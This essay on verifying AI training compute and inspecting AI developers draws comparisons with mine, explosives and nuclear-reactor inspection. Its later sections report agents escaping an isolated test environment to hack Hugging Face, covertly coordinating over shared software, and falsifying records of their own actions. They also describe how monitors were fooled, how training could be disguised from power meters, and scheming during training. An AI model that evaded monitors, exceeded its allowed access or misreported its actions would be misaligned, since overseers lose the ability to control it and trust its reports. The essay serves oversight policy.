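| **Innocent:** a job crashed and repeated lost work | Error messages and saved copies of the model |
| **Innocent:** customers ran simulations without counting operations | Customers' descriptions and software records |
| **Suspicious:** someone kept a job out of the log | Electricity use, network traffic and staff accounts |
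| **Suspicious:** a developer understated a run's size | The number of weights and tokens |
| **Suspicious:** a customer logged training as serving users | Records of users' requests |

The assumed utilization largely determines the size of the gap.

| Assumed utilization | Expected operations | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | None; the log exceeds the estimate |
| **35%** | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (11%) |
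| **40%** | 10.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ (22%) |
| **45%** | 11.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ (31%) |
| **50%** | 12.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ (38%) |

If utilization is 31.2 percent, the gap disappears. An error of four percentage points is enough to hide a training run at the European threshold, or to falsely indicate one. Real utilization varies far more, from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, according to Baker and colleagues. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example above, 2 percent of the total is about a fifth of the European threshold.

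The inspector can remove some of the uncertainty by counting hours first. The building had 72 million chip-hours in the month, and the hours in the log, the repair records and the idle time should add up to that total. If the operator says the logged jobs used every hour, their utilization must have been about 31 percent, and the inspector can ask whether those jobs should have run faster.

Baker and colleagues describe one method that assumes every job ran efficiently, so that a company can't hide a secret run by claiming poor performance. At 50 percent utilization, the logged operations would account for only 45 million chip-hours, and an honest operator with slow software would have to explain the other 27 million. The paper suggests helping such companies become more efficient. A domestic inspectorate could more simply rerun a few of the jobs and measure their speed.

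Electricity use can also narrow the possibilities. If 22,000 chips had been idle and drawn a tenth of their full power, the building would have used roughly 14 megawatts less than with every chip at full load, a difference a meter could easily detect. A meter would be less useful for distinguishing a secret job from a slow one, because both keep the chips busy.

Factories that make nuclear fuel check for missing uranium by adding deliveries to the opening stock, subtracting shipments and comparing the result with a new measurement. The two figures rarely match exactly, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires an investigation when the difference is too large for measurement error to explain. An investigation may not explain it either. In 1965, a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for about 200 pounds of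 highly enriched uranium, and people still dispute whether it went into waste or to Israel.

An AI inspectorate should likewise publish how large a gap it will tolerate, based on measurements at real data centers, and carry each month's gap forward to the next. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A monthly gap of 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations is too small to hide a run of 10²⁶, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, within one month. Gaps of that size would add up to enough in four and a half months, or sooner for a developer with several data centers.

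### A gun lasts and a computation doesn't

Inspectors can discover that a rifle is missing by counting the stock, even if the register is wrong. Counting AI chips establishes only how much computing was possible, because a chip looks the same after a forbidden job as after a permitted one. Most of the evidence of what the chips did is in the operator's own records.

A gun dealer's records can be checked against the invoices its supplier keeps. Comparing records is least reliable when a developer trains models on its own chips, because it writes both the job log and the list of runs, and the two will still agree if it omits the same run from both. Training does leave one lasting object, the weights, but copies have no serial numbers, and 400 billion weights at two bytes each come to 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive.

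### Making the records harder to fake

A tamper-evident log makes it difficult to change an entry later without detection. Software adds to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so altering an old entry would change every later code. If the operator sent the latest code to the inspectorate every day, it couldn't rewrite the records of last month's jobs unnoticed. Web browsers have used such logs for years to check the certificates that identify websites, so an AI law could require them now. Like the mine's unalterable book, however, they wouldn't reveal an entry that was false from the start.

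The chips could do some of the recording themselves. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers these the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because the makers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through the chip's built-in software. The counters would still be useful for finding honest mistakes. Meters that resist tampering don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If chipmakers started today, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034.

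An inspector could also rerun part of a training job. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and the inspector would pick two consecutive copies at random and repeat the training between them. If the result matched the second copy closely enough, that part of the log would probably be accurate. Between rival countries, this requires a computer that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to detect data designed to fool the test. Domestic inspectors would have an easier job because they could watch the rerun on the company's own machines. Scher and Thiergart say that more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for missing technology.

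Sensors outside the chips have improved quickly in 2026. Chips that train a model together work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, with a meter taking at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step succeeded. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the method also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

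*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil around the supply cable of a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, to measure the current and test whether it matched the declared work. The method detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with the declared job of serving users, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of correctly declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

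Kimpson's method also depends on a reference recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while making the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording in person.

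## Physical inspection of equipment and data centers

A record can be false from the start, so inspectors also examine the equipment itself. Mine inspectors take measurements, explosives investigators check locks and distances, and reactor inspectors mostly walk around and watch.

### Mines and explosives magazines

A mine inspector uses MSHA's own instruments, so the operator can't adjust the result. Methane can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15 percent of the air, but federal rules require action at 1 percent. If the inspector's detector shows that level where people are working, the crew must switch off electrical equipment and improve the airflow. At 1.5 percent, everyone except the people fixing the problem must leave the affected area.

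To measure airflow, the inspector holds an anemometer, a small windmill that measures air speed, in the tunnel and multiplies the speed by the tunnel's cross-sectional area. In a tunnel 20 feet wide and 6 feet high, air moving at 80 feet a minute delivers 9,600 cubic feet a minute. That is just above the 9,000 that coal mines generally need at the last open passage before the coal face.

Coal dust is harder to judge by eye, because a thin black layer can lie on top of white limestone. So the inspector collects dust from the floor, walls and roof and sends it to a laboratory, which measures how much of it won't burn. The rules require at least 80 percent. To check the roof for loose rock, the inspector taps it with a bar, since solid rock rings and a loose slab sounds hollow. On electrical machines, the inspector slides a thin metal gauge into the joints of the housing, because a gap of more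 than a few thousandths of an inch could let a flame inside ignite gas outside.

An ATF investigator checks how a business has built and locked its explosives magazines. A permanent magazine for high explosives typically needs a steel door with a hardwood lining and two separate locks, and steel hoods must protect any padlocks from being cut. The investigator also checks the distance to the nearest buildings and roads. The minimum distance depends on the amount stored, so ATF can determine the area at risk from that amount. A magazine holding 1,000 pounds must stand at least 800 feet from an inhabited building, or 400 feet if an earth bank or similar barrier stands between them.

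### Reactor walkdowns

NRC inspectors rely more on observation than on measurement. In a walkdown, an inspector follows a safety system through the plant and checks that its valves, switches and power supplies are set up as the drawings and procedures require. The NRC tells inspectors to prioritize watching tests and other work over reading about it, and to use documents and interviews to confirm what they have seen.

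The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), the current guidance for resident inspectors, describes their rounds outside formal inspections. These rounds take about 804 hours a year at a site with two reactors. In the control room, inspectors look for alarms, unexpected settings and slow changes in readings, and ask whether the operators have noticed them. On tours, they look for rust, leaks, loose bolts and damaged cables, especially in places they haven't visited recently. They can enter some rooms only when the reactor is shut down, so they have to plan those visits ahead. If radiation keeps them out, they can look at the owner's photographs and video. When a question takes more than about half an hour, they open a formal inspection.

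The NRC uses computer models to help choose what to inspect. The models estimate how much each part's failure would add to the risk of an accident, so an emergency generator gets much more attention than the office lighting. But the agency warns inspectors that these rankings don't fully capture the importance of passive parts, which have no moving pieces and only have to stay intact, and the most serious problem that resident inspectors have missed involved such a part.

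### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio has a pressurized water reactor. A thick steel lid, called the vessel head, closes the vessel that holds the fuel, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, escaping water turns to steam and leaves the acid behind, and under some conditions the acid quickly corrodes ordinary steel.

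The industry had known about cracked nozzles since a French plant found one in 1991. Two years later, American plant owners argued that visual inspections would reveal any leak well before the lid lost a dangerous amount of steel, and the NRC agreed. In 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

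FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff began drafting an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002, after the company gave misleading answers. In early March, workers were repairing the third nozzle when it tipped to one side. A cavity of 20 to 30 square inches next to the nozzle extended through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel, down to a lining that was not designed to hold back the coolant.

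The plant had resident inspectors throughout. They couldn't see the lid on their rounds because it sits under insulation inside the sealed reactor building, and people can examine it only during a shutdown. But rust and boric acid had been clogging air filters inside the building, and a resident inspector saw the photograph of rust-red deposits during the 2000 shutdown. An NRC investigation team concluded that evidence of corrosion went back to at least 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

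NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, concluded that the damage was preventable. It gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it:

- the NRC, the plant and the industry had not followed up on similar leaks elsewhere, some of them decades old;
- the plant's owner had not given safety problems enough attention;
- the NRC had not combined the information it already had when it judged the plant's performance.

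The NRC and the industry had assumed that boric acid on the hot lid would dry into harmless crystals. Tests had shown that acid solution from a leaking nozzle could remove about 4 inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew about them. At that rate, acid could get through the lid in 20 months. Davis-Besse ran for about 22 months between its 2000 and 2002 shutdowns, so even a perfect inspection in 2000 might not have been enough. The NRC had also never checked whether plants were doing the visual inspections that the 1993 argument depended on.

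Senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003, the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to inspect the bare metal of their lids and to test the nozzles with methods that can find cracks the eye can't see. In 2004, it told resident inspectors to review how plants track coolant leaks, and the inspectors now pay special attention to unexplained leaks above a tenth of a gallon a minute. The direct inspections of the lid are the more important change, because tracking leaks wouldn't have been enough at Davis-Besse. The task force found that a leak too small to measure directly could do this kind of damage.

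An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it accepted developers' untested assumptions about which warning signs are harmless.

### Counting chips by sample

An inspector at a data center could start with serial numbers, as ATF does. AI chips sit inside servers, under heavy coolers, so inspectors usually have to take a server out of service to read the numbers on its chips. At an hour per server, ten crews would need 52 days to check a building with 100,000 chips. Software can list all the serial numbers in minutes, but the operator controls the software. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically checking a random sample of the chips on the list.

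Suppose 1 percent of the listed chips are missing or altered. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the sample has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip. Even if all 300 chips were in different servers, ten crews could finish in 30 hours.

The size of the building hardly affects this result, but the share of bad chips matters a great deal.

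| Bad chips in a building with 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **5,000 (5%)** | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| **1,000 (1%)** | 95% | About 300 |
| **100 (0.1%)** | 26% | About 3,000 |
| **10 (0.01%)** | 3% | About 26,000 |

For large training runs, a sample of 300 is enough. A thousand stolen H100s would need nearly ten months to reach the European threshold, and a hundred would need about eight years. Taking a few chips from each of many buildings would not help a company either. If it took 100 from each of ten such buildings, each inspection would have only a 26 percent chance of detecting the theft, but the chance that at least one of the ten would detect it is again 95 percent.

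The calculation assumes that the inspector's test always recognizes a bad chip. If the test misses half of the altered chips, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. The inspector also has to draw the random numbers on site and keep anyone from moving good chips into the empty slots. A sample from the list can't reveal chips that were never on it, so the inspector should also pick servers from the floor and check that they are on the list.

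Chip failures complicate the count because an operator could explain a missing chip by saying it had broken. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a building with 100,000 chips would have about 1,500 such failures every three months, more than the 1 percent in the example. To close this loophole, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

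A chip that is present may still have been altered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that inspectors look for tampering with security features such as location tracking, and compare what they find with the data center's reports of how it used its chips.

### Cables, cooling, cameras and seals

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, much more than chips that answer users' requests. The cables between servers are therefore some evidence of what a hall is used for. If an operator says a hall only serves users, but every server has the fast links that training requires, the inspector should ask why.

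Scher and Thiergart would go further by restricting the links between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group and slow ones to everything else, which would make a large training run impractical. Inspectors could check this with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. But the slow links might also prevent the chips from handling images and video for ordinary users. Ansari is more skeptical, because new training methods need less communication and nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without harming other work. For a domestic inspectorate that allows training, inspecting cables to check the operator's declarations is more useful than restricting the links.

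An operator could bypass the electricity meter, but an inspector could check its reading by measuring the cooling, because nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat. If 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts and the water that carries away their heat warms by 10 degrees Celsius, about 167 liters must flow through every second. An inspector could measure the flow and the water's temperature on the way in and out with the agency's own instruments, much as a mine inspector measures air. The result would have the same limits as an electricity reading.

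Cameras and seals help monitor a site between inspectors' visits. A seal is a tag that visibly breaks when someone opens whatever it is attached to. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. In a data center, cameras would record anyone removing chips or changing cables. Seals would be more of a nuisance there than on a container of uranium, because technicians often open servers. They would work best on spare chips in storage and on machines that are supposed to stay off.

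### Chips that identify themselves

In hardware attestation, a chip proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key built in by its maker. The message can also identify the firmware the chip is running. Nvidia's H100 chips already have such keys, and cloud companies use the feature for security. An inspector could check thousands of chips this way without opening a server. But if someone extracted a chip's key, another computer could sign messages as if it were that chip.

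A similar method can estimate a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method could reveal that a chip had left the country, but not which room it was in.

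Attestation is much less ready for proving what a chip has computed. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips didn't yet cover jobs running on several chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Baker and colleagues describe using separate devices instead, which would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Inspectors could add some versions of these devices to existing machines, but engineers still have to design suitable devices and methods for analyzing the data.

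| Check | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting and identifying chips on site** | Highly feasible within a year | Possible now |
| **Watching gates and perimeters** | Highly feasible within two years | Not rated separately |
| **Seals and other signs of tampering** | Highly feasible in one to five years | Not rated separately |
| **Measuring power** | Easy to fool without access to the code | Possible now as a rough check |
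| **Limiting links between chips** | Promising, with minor changes to existing equipment | Speculative inside chips; near-term outside them |
| **Locating chips by signal delay** | Highly feasible in two to four years | Near-term in software |
| **Attestation that resists a determined attacker** | At least two years away | Needs more research |

Scher and Thiergart considered governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. An American inspectorate would mostly face companies, whose engineers could go to prison for helping to deceive it, so some of the weaker methods might be good enough for domestic inspections. According to both papers, the methods that are ready are those closest to a traditional inspection.

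### Resident inspectors as a precedent for a treaty

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work toward superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Inspectors could use cameras, power and heat measurements, network readings and features built into the chips. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

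Scher and colleagues cite the NRC's resident inspectors and the federal inspectors who must be present for American slaughterhouses to operate as precedents for continuous government monitoring of private businesses. The slaughterhouse is the better comparison because, under the draft, inspectors would have to give written approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it began. Resident inspectors don't approve a nuclear plant's daily work, and they check only a small sample of it. The NRC's example supports giving officials an office in a data center, but Davis-Besse is a reason not to treat their presence as proof that nothing is wrong.

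### What a walk through a data center can't show

To an inspector walking through, a data center that is training a model to predict the weather can look just like one training a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Even with instruments, the inspector can learn at most that a large training job is probably running. To find out which model is being trained and what it is for, the inspector needs the job logs and the developer's own files. Finding out whether the model is dangerous requires testing the model itself, and tests may not be able to show this until training is well under way.

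A mine inspector can identify a hazard from a methane reading alone, because methane at 5 percent is dangerous whatever the operator intends. The closest equivalent for AI is the number of operations in a training run, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

Finished models are even harder to monitor from the outside. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In 2025 they were somewhat reassured that existing models didn't clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. Developers now use their models for a growing share of that research, so monitoring only training would miss more than it would have in 2025.

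### Hazards that don't stay in the building

All three agencies can control a hazard by controlling a place, because coal seams and reactors don't move and an explosives magazine endangers only what is near it. AI hazards are much less tied to a place.

A developer can spread its work across many sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with the capacity of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could together reach the European threshold in about a month, if slow connections between them didn't delay the work. Those connections are still an obstacle for the largest models, but Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. An inspectorate that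 visited only the largest buildings would give developers a reason to improve these methods.

The chips can also be in another country. An American developer can rent them remotely from a foreign cloud company, and a U.S. inspector would have no right to enter the data center. Congress could still require the developer to report all its large training runs, wherever they take place, and to rent only from companies that agree to inspections. Belfield also suggests pressuring governments by denying advanced chips to countries without an approved inspection system. That would work only while those countries couldn't get good chips elsewhere, and China is already developing its own supply.

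Copied weights are the hardest problem. The 800-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take less than 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. MSHA can protect miners from a dangerous tunnel by ordering them out. Closing a data center would stop a training run, but it wouldn't affect a copy of the model already running somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights inside a strongly guarded data center and closely monitoring everything the model does there. This could work for a model that has never left the building, but not for one whose developer has published the weights.

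## Examining models and a developer's internal systems

The developer's own files and staff hold most of the evidence about what a model does and how well the company guards against its risks. No American law gives an official the right to enter a developer's offices and examine that evidence. The closest AI counterpart to a resident inspector is therefore an outside researcher working at the company's invitation. In 2026, two AI companies let researchers from private nonprofit groups work on their premises.

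Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release, through much the same interface that customers use. Charnock and colleagues explain that this misses how developers use their newest models internally. The models act as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, including research on the next model. The danger depends on what the agents can access and how closely the developer monitors them. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the copy matched the original, which changes constantly.

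Several incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed this gap. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

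### METR at Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models. In March 2026, one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise was also a trial of embedded assessment. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems, and its employees answered his questions.

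Rein found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, according to METR (2026). Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and he could reliably fool the monitors, which are also AI models. The company fixed one gap within a day. He concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack.

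METR judged that none of this severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report. One reason was that the models of the time were bad at finding such weaknesses. Rein compiled 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked models to tell which were which. The best model scored 59 percent, not much better than guessing. A human researcher scored about 90 percent on a sample of 12. That comparison was reassuring in March, but it is weak evidence about later models. Rein wrote that much of his confidence depended on agents not knowing how the monitoring worked.

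Anthropic received a 26-page report, and METR published fuller findings in May. The exercise covered only part of the monitoring, and METR doesn't report checking whether employees responded properly to alarms. At 40 hours a week, Rein would have spent about 120 hours on the exercise. MSHA spends almost twice as long inspecting an average coal mine each year.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

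After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits of two days each between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had planned only one visit and added the others after the investigators asked how it had put together the data and pointed out that some was missing.

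The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had turned a piece of shared software into a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were taking a cybersecurity test in which many tasks were impossible, and they seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials.

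OpenAI supplied roughly 1,300 transcripts, and nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth. But the investigators couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI also agreed to only seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. That left out the agents' use of similar message boards since May, their later break-ins into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and planned repairs. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complained that the evaluators then had to "go on tour explaining all the things they weren't allowed to do".

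Even within those limits, there was far too much for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attacking agents, and METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception in their work. Mine inspectors bring MSHA's own instruments, but the investigators at OpenAI had to use the company's model. An AI inspectorate should bring analysis software based on another developer's model, and preferably on more than one.

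### What the companies promised

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and the evaluators would help the public verify that companies were doing what they said. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

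Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic acted on its promise within about a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in mid-October that it had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. Their access has set limits, but OpenAI has agreed to let them explain those limits publicly.

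Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but argued that they provide less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI is not obliged to provide the rest, whereas a reactor owner that let NRC inspectors see only selected systems would violate a federal regulation.

### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues' paper for GovAI came out nine days after the pledges. It lists seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle and recommends an answer to each.

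| Question | GovAI's recommendation | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** what do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models have the intended goals | NRC samples the systems most important to safety |
| **Access:** how do they get information? | From systems, staff and documents, on a par with comparable employees | NRC inspectors move freely; MSHA inspectors take their own measurements |
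| **Duration:** how long do they stay? | Continuously | NRC resident inspectors |
| **Timing:** what prompts a closer look? | Serious incidents and major changes | MSHA adds visits when a mine releases more methane |
| **Terms:** what governs the visit? | A contract agreed in advance | A statute, regulations or a license |
| **Publication:** what does the public see? | A detailed report at least every three months | NRC residents' quarterly reports |
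| **Escalation:** who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board | The inspector already works for the regulator |

Monitoring is the easiest of these subjects to compare with an existing inspection, because testing an AI monitor resembles testing a mine's methane monitor with a known mixture of gas. An evaluator can have an agent attempt something forbidden in a controlled setting, then check whether the monitor raises an alarm, whether the alarm reaches a person, and whether that person acts in time. Anthropic has tried part of this itself by testing its training monitors with known forms of cheating, and the monitors reliably detected about 90 percent of them. Nobody has set a pass mark for AI monitors like the one for methane monitors.

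A high average rate of monitoring can also hide an important gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, Charnock and colleagues note, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended those monitors. Similarly, resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant toured it all year but couldn't see the reactor's lid. Evaluators should start with the most dangerous things agents do and check who or what monitors them, much as the NRC chooses its samples by risk.

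The assessments differ most from the work of the three inspectorates in their timing and terms. Both of the first assessments took place because the developer wanted them, and a company may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects good results. A contract also has to settle matters that the law settles for the NRC, such as whether the company can sue an evaluator over a test that goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues recommend a promise not to sue over testing within the agreed scope. They also discuss, but don't recommend, a clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, whereas a plant owner can contest an NRC report but can't cancel it.

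GovAI's recommendation on publication closely follows existing practice at reactors. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish their evidence, the limits on their access and any recommendations the company hasn't carried out. The developer would then publish its own plan, with reasons for rejecting any of the advice. Under the weaker options, the public would learn little. If a company announces only that a review took place, readers may assume it went well.

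A private evaluator is weakest at escalation. METR's account of the Anthropic exercise describes no procedure for when the company declines to fix a weakness. Under GovAI's plan, such a case would go to the board. A government body would be brought in only later, as embedded assessments mature, partly because developers who are free to refuse might stop inviting evaluators. That concession is reasonable for a voluntary program, but a law could make it unnecessary.

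### Access during training

Once workers have poured a reactor's concrete, nobody can see the steel bars inside, so the NRC also inspects plants during construction. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a similar case for assessing AI models during training, to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model can pass every test of its final version if it is careful about when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. Copies saved earlier in training, before the model became so careful, might show the problem openly.

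Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but there is some evidence that relevant behavior changes over that period. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, in which explicit signs that the model knew it was being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training.

Apollo proposes starting with tests of saved copies of the model, which reveal little about how the developer works. As trust grows, evaluators would examine the training data and the tasks used in training. They would also review a log of problems that arose during training and how the developer responded. For example, a developer might see alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Each such fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to look well-behaved. NRC inspectors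 similarly check whether repairs made under a plant's corrective action program removed the cause of a problem or just the symptom.

Evaluators also need something definite to check, and scheming has no equivalent of the published mine standards in *Dewey*. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests four claims that every developer should be able to support:

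- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls;
- demanding tests found no tendency to do so;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- the company would have detected the reasoning behind any attempt.

An evaluator could confirm or refute each claim separately, which leaves less room for personal judgment than asking whether a model is "safe".

Assessments during training can run alongside the developer's work, so they needn't delay a release. Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't learn to analyze training without seeing it, and developers hesitate to open their most valuable files to people who are still learning. Apollo suggests that outsiders practice on old training runs, whose secrets have lost much of their value.

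### Protecting secrets

Some information, such as training data, is valuable to a competitor only in bulk. Companies can protect it by having evaluators work on company-managed laptops or in a locked room, and by checking whatever leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that such controls can make a visit safer than remote testing, in which an intruder who breaks into the evaluator's network may then get into the developer's.

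An evaluator may learn of an algorithmic improvement simple enough to describe in a sentence, and restrictions on laptops can't stop them from remembering it. The main protections against this risk are confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under a similar rule could pose less of a risk than the developer's own staff, some of whom can go straight to a competitor.

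Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators need to keep some tests private, because a developer that had seen the questions could prepare a model for them. Similarly, a mine inspector doesn't tell the operator which tunnel comes next. Company-managed laptops make this privacy hard to protect, since they give the developer a way to record every test. An AI evaluator should be able to run at least some tests on equipment that the developer has checked for security but can't monitor.

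Deciding what to publish is a separate problem. A company that wants the NRC to withhold information from the public must identify it and explain in a sworn statement why it is confidential. Under 10 CFR 2.390, the agency then decides whether to withhold it, and can weigh the public's interest in the information against the harm disclosure would do to the company. The NRC also keeps details of weaknesses in a plant's security out of its public reports, although its own staff can read them.

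AI developers have usually had the final say over what outside inspectors publish. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report except the basic scope and terms of the visit, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Amodei has proposed a narrower right for Anthropic to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to other parties, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

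Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His criticism goes too far, because publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. The problem is that the company decides what counts as sensitive. An AI law could copy the NRC by having a government office read the full report and rule on disputed passages.

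### Whole-Lab Inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much broader access, to verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would send inspectors to the other's leading AI companies, where they could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and get read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Companies already keep most of these records, so the plan needs no new technology. Inspectors could enforce rules that power meters can't check, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human involvement.

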